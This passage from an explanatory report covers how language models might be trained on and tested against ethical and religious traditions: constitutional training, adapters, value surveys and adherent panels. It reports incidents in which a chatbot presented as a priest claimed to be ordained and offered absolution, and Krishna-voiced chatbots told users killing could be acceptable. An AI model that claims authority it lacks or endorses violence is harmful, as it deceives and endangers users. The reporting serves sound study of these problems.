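Zhang and Lu want authority to depend more on exposure to harm. They object to treating "Indigenous communities" or "Western societies" as units with fixed preferences, because a well-paid software engineer and a content moderator in the same country may experience AI very differently. They think people who bear disproportionate risks, including moderators and speakers of marginalised languages, should have a meaningful part in shaping and contesting what systems do. This would give the student a stronger voice than an uncle who only has opinions. The parents would still have a say, because they spent their savings and also stand to lose. Zhang and Lu do not explain how to measure exposure, and being harmed by a system does not by itself give someone an understanding of Confucius.

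Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a tradition teaches with whether a system should apply that teaching to a particular person. Scholars and practised adherents are usually the better judges of what it teaches, provided that they include dissenters. But when a system might apply the teaching to people, those who will live with the result have a claim to a say that knowledge of the tradition cannot replace. A developer could use scholars to check an account of filial piety and still let the student decide whether to receive advice based on it.

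The questions are not completely separate, because people who suffer under a rule have a reason to re-examine the texts behind it, as Ambedkar did. A panel that admitted only recognised authorities could have excluded him. Someone also has to choose the judges before any judge can approve the choice. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in founding a constitution, and ask designers to be honest about who is designing the process, under what mandate, and how they are held accountable.

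## Training a language model on a tradition's texts and principles

Suppose a group of Confucian scholars has agreed that a model should "preserve harmony in the family". Developers then have to change the model's weights to reflect that principle, often through constitutional training, in which a language model applies written principles to thousands of cases instead of people doing so. The model fills in whatever the principle leaves out with what it learned in pretraining, which may include a very different idea of harmony from the scholars'.

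### One principle in constitutional training

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its first step is drafting the principles, and the word "harmony" causes trouble from that step on. In everyday English, a harmonious family is one that gets along and rarely argues. Classical Chinese writers separated harmony from agreement. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an ancient chronicle, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which a cook balances different ingredients. He says a minister adds to the harmony by pointing out the flaws in his ruler's plan, and he compares repeating the ruler's opinion to seasoning water with more water. The scholars' sentence would look right both to them and to someone who took it to mean "avoid arguments".

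The next step is self-critique and revision. Developers collect requests, such as one from the student who wants to leave the degree course their parents paid for. A model trained only to be helpful writes a first answer, perhaps a letter announcing the withdrawal. The developers then give a model the principle and prompt it to criticise and rewrite the answer. The critique might be that the letter could cause conflict, and the rewrite might recommend staying calm, sharing feelings and looking for a compromise, as a popular English-language book on relationships would. A Confucian teacher would instead want the student to speak to the parents in private when they are in a good mood, appeal to their concern for their child, and try again if they refuse. The developers then fine-tune the model on the request and the rewritten answer, which can't restore any of the scholars' meaning lost in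 the revision.

Next, the model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which one follows the principle better. Suppose answer A helps the student raise the subject respectfully, and answer B advises dropping it for the sake of peace. A judging model that equates harmony with calm might give B a 70 per cent chance of being better. The scholars would normally prefer A, because remonstrance is a duty and the student would neglect it by following B.

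Final training can amplify this modest error until it appears in almost every answer. A reward model that learns the 70 per cent figure scores B above A by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With the same penalty of 0.1 as in the earlier example of the two generations, a model that was initially equally likely to give either answer would give B more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It might also respond similarly in other situations, for instance by advising a daughter not to mention her brother's gambling.

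Scholars could catch much of this by writing some of the critiques themselves and judging a few hundred comparisons chosen because the two ideas of harmony favor different answers. Developers could also test the model by replacing "Confucian" with "Ubuntu" throughout the constitution. The revised answers should then propose a family meeting and plainer speech, based on Metz's account of African harmony. If the answers hardly change, the model is probably applying the same default idea of harmony under both names.

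### How GPT-3 summarised other people's values

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far a model's restatement of a text can drift from its source. The researchers, who spoke six languages between them, tested a 2021 version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet done much to align and whose training text was about 93 per cent English. They chose laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear values, often ones that most Americans do not share. They asked the model to summarise each text, then discussed as a group whether the summary preserved its values.

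Under Australia's firearms law, owning a gun is a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of six summaries kept this reasonably well, but one included a warning that the law would end the right to self-defence and a call for Australians to lobby against it. In a passage from *The Second Sex*, Simone de Beauvoir mocks the Western man who wants a woman to resist him just enough to make her surrender flattering. Six of nine outputs changed the passage's meaning, including one that turned it into dating advice about women being bored by nice men and attracted to dangerous ones. Only one of twelve summaries of a French government text kept its idea of secularism as a source of unity and freedom, and several others presented secularism as a defence against Islam.

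By contrast, seven of eight summaries kept the values of a United Nations passage on women's right to decide how many children to have. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated by many countries may resist this kind of drift. They report the same stability for a UNESCO text on AI and the environment, but several of the summaries they print make this doubtful. The original requires people who develop and use AI to reduce its environmental damage, while these summaries mostly praise AI as a tool for conservation. Even if negotiated wording does resist drift, that would do little to protect a minority tradition, because no international committee has agreed on its most distinctive teachings.

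The study cannot show how often such changes happen, because the researchers picked the texts and ran each only a few times, while OpenAI kept updating the model. Some of the outputs may only show that GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, since a model with no training in summarising often continues a text in a familiar style instead. Today's models summarise far better, so the 2021 counts are weak evidence of how often they make such changes. This kind of error still matters for constitutional training, where a model restates a principle every time it writes a critique, and a fluent restatement with the wrong values is harder to notice than a clumsy one.

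Developers could leave all modern text out of pretraining, as one team did by training a model only on pre-1931 text, but few communities could afford to train a capable model from scratch.

### How far a trained ethic carries over

A small amount of training may be enough to bring out an ethical outlook that a model has already learned well. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They start from the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. They call an ethic projectable if a model trained on it behaves as expected in cases unlike those in its training.

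The researchers took Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained it to be helpful without regard for safety. They then wrote four constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, Kant's ethics of duty and Aristotle's ethics of virtue. The fourth described a "subordinate" agent that leaves all ultimate goals to humans, and was adapted from Aristotle's account of the natural slave. A much larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests, following one constitution at a time.

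Each model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. For the "broad" models, the other half covered many kinds of harm, including weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. For the "narrow" models, it covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and examples of illegal acts that also involved misinformation, so they could test the models on a kind of harm absent from their safety training.

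The original helpful model gave unsafe answers more than 90 per cent of the time. Even the worst of the narrow models did so about 56 percentage points less often. The virtue ethics constitution produced the safest broad model overall, but the consequentialist one produced the safest model among those trained only on harassment.

All four constitutions would lead a model to refuse to help a burglar, so a refusal reveals little about the model's ethics. The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of a utilitarian, a follower of moral rules, a virtuous person or someone who defers to authority. They gave each model up to 4 points for agreeing with its own ethic more than with the others, and up to 4 for agreeing with that ethic more than the other models did.

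| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Duty-based | 6 | 8 |
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and duty-based results are the most impressive. The developers used the same harmful requests for every constitution, so the difference in moral outlook must have come from how the larger model rewrote the answers. The perfect scores for virtue ethics are less impressive because the original model already tended to agree with it. The broad subordinate model scored low partly because it often avoided a clear answer. It openly disagreed with only 5 per cent of the statements about deference.

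This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on a tradition, with two reservations. Endorsing a statement about duty is much easier than giving good advice in a hard case. All four constitutions also came from Western philosophy, which English-language training text discusses at length. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an ethic poorly represented in pretraining data would carry over less well, however good it is, but they did not test one. Confucian ethics has a large written literature, mostly in Chinese, while much of Ubuntu is oral. If the hypothesis is right, brief training on Ubuntu might bring out what the model absorbed from management books and tourist brochures that use the word.

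### Varshney's architecture

Varshney's proposal, which the first section introduced as a case against moral absolutism, also includes a design for a system. It has to meet four requirements:

1. The model must be open enough for application developers to adjust it to their users' values and local rules.
2. Values must come from the communities that will use the system, and may depend on context and relationships.
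3. Communities must be able to express values in forms other than commands.
4. The methods must be cheap and accessible enough for those communities to use.

He explains the last requirement with a story from the *Mahābhārata*. Ekalavya, a tribal boy, wants to learn archery from the royal teacher Droṇa, who turns him away. He practises in front of a statue of Droṇa and becomes the best archer in the world. When Droṇa finds out, he asks for the boy's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney likens Ekalavya's archery to a freely available model that only a rich company can afford to adapt, because what is demanded in return for access makes the knowledge useless.

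The design starts from a base model with open weights. Each community supplies its own sources, such as stories, rules or works of art. Engineers turn these into adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier, and store the adapters in a public library where anyone can revise them. A program Varshney calls an orchestrator applies one adapter or a combination, based on the request and a structured description of the social setting. Varshney prefers adapters to other methods mainly because of cost. Collecting large-scale human feedback is too expensive for most communities, and putting instructions into every request makes each answer more expensive.

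The orchestrator would use a contextual bandit, an algorithm whose name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler with several machines must try each to find out what it pays, and learns nothing from a play about the machines left alone. In the contextual version, the gambler sees some information before each choice. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, use a version in which the expected reward of option k is

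E[r_k | c] = μ_k · c

Here c is a list of numbers describing the context, and μ_k is a list of weights that the algorithm learns for option k. The algorithm multiplies each number in c by the matching weight in μ_k and adds up the results.

Suppose the first number in c is 1 if a request concerns the user's parents, and the second is 1 if it concerns an employer. The algorithm has learned weights of (0.8, 0.3) for a family adapter and (0.4, 0.7) for a workplace adapter. For the student, c is (1, 0), so the family adapter scores higher, 0.8 to 0.4. For an employee with a complaint about a manager, c is (0, 1), and the workplace adapter scores higher, 0.7 to 0.3. If the manager is also the employee's father, c is (1, 1) and the adapters tie at 1.1.

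The algorithm starts with little information about the weights. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues use, it draws a random but plausible set of weights for each option, chooses the option that scores highest under them, observes the reward and updates its estimates. The draws vary widely while the estimates are uncertain, so the algorithm tries different options, and they vary less as evidence accumulates.

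This requires a reward after every choice, and Varshney does not specify one. If the reward were the user's approval, the student who wants to leave would train the orchestrator to choose whichever adapter endorses leaving. If scholars supplied the reward, they would have to rate a steady stream of answers. A standard contextual bandit also treats each choice as independent, so it would not account for the two remonstrances the parents had already ignored unless someone had included the count in the context.

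Del Pinal and colleagues warn that training a model on a mix of examples from several constitutions could give it several half-formed characters, any of which might determine its behavior in a new situation. Combining Confucian and Ubuntu adapters, which they did not discuss, could cause the same problem, and no community would have approved the result.

### What has been built

Noothigattu and colleagues successfully used a contextual bandit in Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They trained two policies. One maximised the score, which included 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. The other learned by inverse reinforcement learning from players who never ate ghosts. The bandit chose between the two policies at every step, and observers could see which was in control. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) reports that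 changing the trade-off setting made Pac-Man either spare the ghosts or score more points.

The designer chooses that setting, so the ban on eating ghosts is only as strict as the designer wants. A rights floor could not work this way, because no number of points is supposed to justify an exception.

Varshney and other IBM researchers have also built tools for turning a document into training data. In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) applied them to IBM's own rules of business conduct, a 46-page document containing 306 policies. They found that training on the raw text teaches a model the vocabulary of the rules but not how to apply them. They therefore extracted paragraphs, call-out boxes, and questions and answers from the document. Language models generated about 100,000 more examples from these, of which the researchers used about 76,000. The researchers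 also wrote some short scenarios by hand that comply with a policy, break it or leave the matter unclear. In one, an employee declines to tell a friend about a confidential deal.

They fine-tuned one of IBM's Granite models on the questions and answers, and let it look up passages as it answered. In one demonstration, a user asks what inside information about a new IBM fund to send to a brother who runs a start-up. The unaligned model defines inside information, while the aligned one answers "None" and explains why. Achintalwar and colleagues give a few such examples but no overall scores. The method also starts from a document that an institution has already debated and adopted. Ubuntu has no such document, though a company does. The researchers leave fables and folklore to future work.

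Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, come closer to combining several moral outlooks. They trained five copies of a model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and a further model to merge their answers according to a user's "moral profile". The loyalty model's answers conformed to loyalty about 98 per cent of the time, up from 74 per cent, but the program that measured this had also supplied the rewards in training. They evaluated the merged answers by counting the words shared with reference answers. This is a poor test of moral reasoning because opposite advice can contain the same words, as in "Stay, and do not tell them" and "Do not stay, and tell them". *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) continues this approach by splitting the five models' answers into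 small moral statements and combining those. The five values are categories from moral psychology, and neither system contains the teaching of a particular tradition.

Storing and switching adapters is no longer a serious obstacle. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system designed to serve thousands of adapters, although each request must specify which one to use. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), a model selects which adapters to use and in what order, but for general problem solving rather than for applying moral values. The main parts that are still only proposals are adapters made from communities' own stories and art, a moral orchestrator for language models, and a way to test the combination. Varshney says that no benchmarks exist for context-specific duties.

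### Teaching by story

Stories are the hardest part of the design because training methods mostly use explicit instructions. An episode from an epic, or a dance or painting of it, has no such instructions, so audiences have to connect it to their own lives.

Early experiments show that machines can learn some social norms from stories. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison described a method that starts with many people's stories about an everyday errand, such as picking up a prescription. Software works out the usual order of events, and an agent earns rewards for following it. Stealing the medicine would be quicker, but people in the stories wait in line and pay, so the agent learns to do the same.

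In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), Md Sultan Al Nahian and colleagues trained models to classify descriptions of behaviour as acceptable or not, using *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. The models could also classify events from unrelated fiction with little or no extra training, though less accurately.

Both experiments used stories in which the right behaviour was easy to extract. Training on the errand stories rewards whatever most people do, which would make an unjust custom look correct. In the comic strip, the character who performs an action shows whether it is right or wrong. The *Mahābhārata* doesn't label actions this way. Yudhiṣṭhira, a model of honesty, misleads his teacher, and listeners have to judge the deception for themselves. A classifier that marked it as simply right or wrong would leave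 out that judgement, which is the reason for telling the story.

A further difficulty is that the tale of Ekalavya supports several lessons. It can teach devotion to a teacher, since the boy accepts his teacher's demand without complaint. Many Dalit and tribal readers see a high-born teacher crippling a talented outsider, and Varshney finds a lesson about the downsides of technology. Engineers training an adapter with Alignment Studio's methods would have to write questions and answers about the story, and so choose among these lessons. That would be the kind of explicit instruction Varshney wanted to avoid. The engineers could instead keep several retellings and rival commentaries and train the model to discuss them, but someone asking for advice may want a single answer.

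### Traditions with a teaching authority

Some traditions give developers much more definite material. In the Catholic Church, the pope and the bishops in communion with him have recognised authority to teach, and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* sets out much of that teaching in numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph 2230, which covers the student's case, adult children have the right and duty to choose their profession and should willingly seek their parents' advice, while parents should not pressure them. A developer could train a model on this paragraph and check the model's answers against it with far less guesswork than "preserve harmony" involves.

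The official text used for training also has to be current. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty, which had allowed executions in very rare cases, to call the punishment inadmissible. An adapter trained on the earlier edition would then have confidently given outdated teaching. Many Catholics disagree with official teaching, notably on contraception, so doctrine and believers' opinions are separate targets here too.

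Sunni Islam has a highly developed jurisprudence but no equivalent of the pope. Jurists work from the Quran, reports about the Prophet, scholarly consensus and analogy. They sort acts into five classes, which include "recommended" and "disliked" as well as "obligatory" and "forbidden". A fatwa is a qualified scholar's opinion, and scholars of different schools can legitimately disagree. For example, most Hanafi jurists hold that an adult woman can contract her own marriage without her father's consent, while the other three main Sunni schools generally require a guardian. A model trained on all four schools without labels might produce an average that no school teaches. With labels, the system could report each school's ruling and prompt the user to specify their school.

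Ubuntu has no official interpreter or agreed text. Confucian ethics has canonical books and long commentaries, but no body whose reading all Confucians accept. Developers working with either tradition have to choose which texts and interpreters to rely on, which gives them more influence over the result. They have less choice when a tradition has an official interpreter, but they can more easily leave out dissenters.

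Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholic teaching. Longbeard says the system searches a library of Church documents and cites the ones it uses. Readers can check its answers against these citations, which is an advantage over a model that relies on its weights alone, though a citation can't show whether the system missed a more relevant text. Catholic teaching also limits who may perform certain acts, and only ordained priests may give absolution. In April 2024 the organisation Catholic Answers released a chatbot presented as a priest, Father Justin. It withdrew the priestly character within days, after users reported that the chatbot claimed to be ordained and offered them absolution. Better training on doctrine would have made the chatbot's answers more accurate but could not have given it the authority to absolve anyone.

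In early 2023, several developers in India released chatbots built on GPT-3 that answered in the voice of Krishna and drew on the *Bhagavad Gītā*. The news site Rest of World reported that some of the chatbots told users it was acceptable to kill if doing so was their dharma. The *Gītā* does contain an argument for fighting, which the chatbots gave to anyone who asked. But Krishna addresses it to Arjuna, a warrior on a battlefield, and it depends on Arjuna's station and the war he is in.

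## Testing whether a model follows the tradition

Chatbots speaking as Krishna failed obviously when they told users that killing could be acceptable, but many failures will be harder to spot. A model sold as Confucian might give the student who hates their degree course polite, sensible advice that no Confucian teacher would give, without the student or the developer noticing. Finding such errors requires comparing the model's answers with the judgements of people who know the tradition. Researchers have more often given models questionnaires written for people, which is easier.

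### Placing models on a map of values

Researchers have run the World Values Survey in more than a hundred countries since 1981. Political scientists use about ten of its questions to place each country on a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A country sits low on it if many respondents say that God is very important in their lives, that children should learn obedience and faith before independence, that abortion is never justifiable, and that people should respect authority more. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. A country sits to the left if its people put economic and physical security first and distrust others, and to the right if they are more tolerant of minorities, more willing to sign petitions and more concerned about the environment.

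In June 2026 *The Economist* put the survey's questions to 25 models in English and placed the models on this map. According to an Italian account, Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, all but one landed in the right-hand half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further right than Sweden, the country furthest to the right. A Czech account, Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, adds that a DeepSeek model was the most secular and that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. The developer's nationality explained little. Tunguz (2026), an investor, notes in *AI Worldviews* that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while two DeepSeek models were at opposite ends of the vertical axis.

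The exception was Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931. It was more conservative and less secular than the others, though less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, which no model resembled. This suggests that the choice of training text matters, but it doesn't show how much, because Talkie may also differ from the other models in size and later training.

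The test shows how models answer a questionnaire in English, which may differ from how they advise people. Barkin, an anthropologist whose own study comes later in this section, mentions research in which Chinese models such as Qwen advised silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommended direct, private correction. Qwen and Gemini were close together on *The Economist*'s map, so a similar position does not guarantee similar advice.

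A position on the map is even weaker evidence that a model follows a tradition. Popular opinion and moral teaching are separate targets, as the first section explained, and the survey also leaves out parts of the teaching. Respondents can say whether children should learn obedience, but no question on either axis covers the Confucian teaching that a good child also remonstrates with their parents. The vertical axis depends heavily on religion, so Japan comes out as highly secular despite its Confucian influences. A model could match Japan's position exactly without having learned anything about filial piety.

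Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose half of a country's respondents answer 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 9. A model that always answers 5 matches the average perfectly, although no respondent holds that view. Models seem to drift towards the middle when asked to portray particular countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that their portraits of all the countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale and far from the real survey results. A model that does this will still look fairly accurate for countries whose real averages are near the middle.

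### How the form of a question changes the score

Neither account of *The Economist*'s test reports how the magazine worded its prompts or how often it repeated them, and both can affect the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much such choices matter. They gave five leading models 180 questions on which they had survey answers from 15 countries, and changed only the presentation, including whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the words of the option.

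The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing how a question was presented often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who reversed the options could therefore report a shift as large as a typical difference between countries, even though the model had not changed.

Khan and colleagues also had the models compare job cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, and on three when they took the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The role changes are weaker evidence than the reversed options, because a manager and an applicant could reasonably want different things from a letter.

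A test's result can depend on whether the model is allowed to express no preference. In earlier research, GPT-4o had appeared to value human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of 11 countries when the model had to favour one side. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. They conclude that the original method helped to produce the result. It may also be that training has taught the model to take a neutral option when one is available, and that the forced choice reveals preferences the neutral option hides. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but it shows that any report of the ranking should describe the format. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which covers models from 2026, still builds its rankings of people, companies and countries from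 forced choices between two options.

Evidence on whether a prompt can give a model a country's outlook is mixed, and a prompt can bring a model's answers closer to a country's while still leaving them far apart. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a given country would, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the average gap between countries. A prompt optimised by software reduced this to 1.94 times. Both ratios are probably exaggerated, because averaging many people's answers narrows the gap between countries. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a more favourable study, in which naming the culture improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries in later models such as GPT-4o.

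The same models also show different values in different tests. Liu and colleagues cite research on ethical dilemmas in which models put the community before the individual 72 per cent of the time, while Jeripity Venkata found that models gave individualist advice. Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model in *The Economist*'s test apart from Talkie, but Il Post notes that when the *Washington Post* asked Grok about American politics, 40 per cent of its answers were left-wing and 33 per cent right-wing. Il Post also describes a study that tested models in 38 languages. In the languages of countries with little press freedom, answers were closer to the local government's positions than answers in English. A developer who tests a Confucian model only in English therefore learns little about how it behaves in Chinese or Korean.

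Surveys can still be useful. Khan and colleagues do not claim that cultural alignment is impossible to measure, and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results. A developer could also run each question in several formats and report the range. A result that held up under these checks would reliably measure how a model answers surveys, but the developer may need to know something else.

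### Culture as something people do

*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that benchmarks have a more basic problem than unstable scores, because they treat culture as a collection of facts and opinions attached to a nationality or religion and never define what a culturally aligned answer would be. A model can score 90 per cent on such a benchmark and still miss what an exchange means to the people in it.

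Their alternative borrows from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. Describing the wink properly requires knowing who is signalling to whom and why. Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", answers that carry this kind of meaning. They say a model must represent a particular, limited cultural setting, be able to produce layered answers, and respond in each answer to the cultural cues in the user's message. They conclude that alignment is a property of individual interactions, not of a model as a whole, and that ethnographers should study how people use the system in real situations.

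This fits the three traditions well. A child's silence could be tact, fear or a remonstrance postponed until the father is in a better mood, and a multiple-choice question cannot distinguish them. But the argument gives too much weight to users by treating them as the ones who attribute cultural meaning. Someone who has lost touch with a tradition, or who is asking in order to learn about it, may accept a bad answer. A buyer comparing two Confucian models also needs some general statement about each. Orlowski and colleagues seem to accept this, since *Taming Cultural Fractals*, their shorter essay on the same theme, calls for new benchmarks of cultural depth. It also suggests a manageable scale for them, such as Vietnamese family dynamics, and a reasonable standard, the competence of an average person.

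### Correct definitions, foreign advice

A study of Indonesian shows the difference between knowing a concept and using it. Gareth Barkin, who has studied Indonesian society for more than thirty years, describes the study in The Jakarta Post. A friend of his had asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. The reply, in perfect Indonesian, advised the friend to put their own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect their boundaries.

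Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility, well-being and several terms that are hard to translate. One was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models' definitions of *malu* included this social side, but when Barkin instead described a situation that involved it, all three models' answers treated it as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. Questions about *pendidikan*, or education, also produced answers about personal autonomy and the labour market, with little about the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has traditionally emphasised.

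The most useful part of the study is the contrast between how the models define a concept and how they respond to situations. All three models would have passed a benchmark that asked only for the meaning of *malu*. In his account, Barkin does not give the number of prompts or the scoring method, and he compared the answers with scholarship on Indonesia, not with what Indonesians would say. A counsellor in Jakarta might also suggest building confidence. Barkin attributes the pattern to English-language training data, which is plausible, but questioning finished models cannot separate the effect of that data from the effect of later training.

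### Whether advice mentions religion

Religion allows a simpler test, because anyone can check whether an answer mentions it. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked models 150 questions that do not mention religion but that a religious person might want religious advice about, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. An answer passed if it referred to any religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, models passed 8.4 per cent of the time.

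Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) gives the number of models as 14, but the paper lists 27. The confusion may come from a companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), which covered 20 models and 14 religious categories. It examined advice about converting from one religion to another and found that every model favoured some religions over others. Christianity Daily reports that models responded favourably to joining agnosticism in 70 per cent of cases, Catholicism in 61 per cent, Sunni Islam in 32 per cent and the Jehovah's Witnesses in 3.1 per cent.

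Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 US adults how likely they thought it was that an answer to a given question would refer to religion. Each participant rated ten questions from a pool of 343, and the average rating was around "maybe". The researchers then kept the 150 questions on which the models' answers differed most from people's expectations.

The researchers selected the questions partly because models left religion out of their answers, which guaranteed a large gap. The 8.4 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often models leave religion out in general. Participants were also imagining a conversation between two ordinary people, and might expect something different from a machine. For example, the benchmark includes "How old is the universe?", and the researchers treat the reply "about 13.8 billion years" as an omission.

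The scoring has problems too. Each model answered each question once, and a single AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, marked the answers, including its own. One answer that the paper gives as an example of no religious content suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also lists grief both among the themes on which models mentioned religion most and among those on which they mentioned it least. The headline claim that models neglect religion mainly in practical matters therefore needs a better test.

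The study's sponsors have an interest in the subject. The research comes from a consortium of four religiously affiliated universities: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. The B. H. Roberts Foundation, named after a Latter-day Saint leader, helped pay for the study, and one author is affiliated with it. This doesn't make the findings false, and the researchers published their questions, survey and judging rules for others to examine. But the interest matters because the scoring counts every mention of religion as a success and never treats one as unwelcome.

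Even a flawless version of the test would not measure how faithfully a model follows a tradition, as Wingate and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model could recommend talking to a priest and then contradict Catholic teaching, or give advice that a priest would approve of without mentioning the Church. *FaithfulBench* (2026) gets closer by testing whether a model's advice upholds or undermines the faith that a user professes. It uses two AI judges from different companies, so the result depends less on one family of models, but such judges still tend to favour answers like their own.

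### A panel of adherents

A better test would put the same new dilemmas to the model and to people who practise and know the tradition, and compare their answers. The earlier discussion of whose judgement counts applies to choosing the panel, which should include dissenters. The test could run as follows:

1. Adherents write dilemmas that have never appeared in print, so that the model cannot have learned the answers. The dilemmas describe a situation without naming the concept it involves, as Barkin did with *malu*.
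2. They write variants of each. Some change a fact that should matter, such as whether the parents have ignored the student once or three times. Others change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.
3. The panellists answer independently, before they see anything from the model.
4. The model answers in the languages that adherents use, several times and in several formats.
5. Panellists judge explanations without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

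Some dilemmas should continue over several exchanges, because a model might give good advice about a first remonstrance and poor advice about a fourth. Liu and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 five-stage dilemmas in which models gave less weight to care and more to fairness as the conflict grew.

The panel should score verdicts and reasons separately, because a model can get one right without the other. Suppose the panel agrees that the student should raise the matter with the parents again.

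| The model's advice | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Speak to them again in private, because they paid for the course out of care for you and would not want you to fail. | Accept | Accept |
| Speak to them again, because you might recover some of the fees. | Accept | Reject |
| Say no more, because they raised you and you owe them respect. | Reject | Accept |
| Say no more, because conflict is bad for your well-being. | Reject | Reject |

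A single combined score would rate the second and third answers equally, although the models that gave them need different corrections. The second model has not learned the tradition's reasons, while the third has learned that children owe their parents respect but not that respect can require remonstrance.

For verdicts, the obvious measure is how often the model agrees with a panellist. But 70 per cent agreement could be excellent or poor, depending on how often the panellists agree with one another and how often two people would agree by luck. Normalised fidelity, F, takes both into account:

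F = (agreement between model and panel − chance) / (agreement within the panel − chance)

If panellists agree with one another 80 per cent of the time, the model agrees with them 70 per cent of the time and chance agreement is 50 per cent, then F = (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.67. The model is two-thirds of the way from chance to the panellists' level of agreement with one another. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it agrees with panellists as often as they agree among themselves.

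Chance is 50 per cent only if there are two answers and people use them about equally. If most dilemmas have the same answer, a model that always gives it will often be right by luck. With chance at 60 per cent, a result of 70 per cent would give F = (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.50. If the 70 per cent came from only 100 independent comparisons, the true figure could easily lie between 61 and 79 per cent, which would put F between 0.37 and 0.97 with chance at 50 per cent. A developer who reported a fidelity of 0.67 from such a small test would be overstating its precision.

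Evaluators can score the model's reasons in a similar way, with a different baseline. Suppose panellists accept 85 per cent of explanations by other adherents, 60 per cent of the model's, and 20 per cent of those by competent outsiders who reason from another ethic. The model then scores (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.62. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, so the variants provide a further check. If the explanation is that the student owes the parents for years of care, the advice should probably change in a variant where the parents abandoned the student in infancy and reappeared last year. If the advice stays the same, the care was probably not affecting it.

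All this costs much more than a questionnaire, so developers may want to replace the panel with a language model, but the evidence is against doing so for non-Western traditions. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. An AI judge with that tendency would mark down a Confucian answer for the features that make it Confucian. A small human panel could at least check a sample of an AI judge's marks.

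A high score also means only that the model agrees with this panel. If the panellists all studied under one teacher, they will agree with one another more than a varied group would, and a model that matches them is faithful to that teacher's school. Later sections discuss further problems with official benchmarks that check for a state's preferred values and with tests for political favouritism.

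### Questions on which adherents disagree

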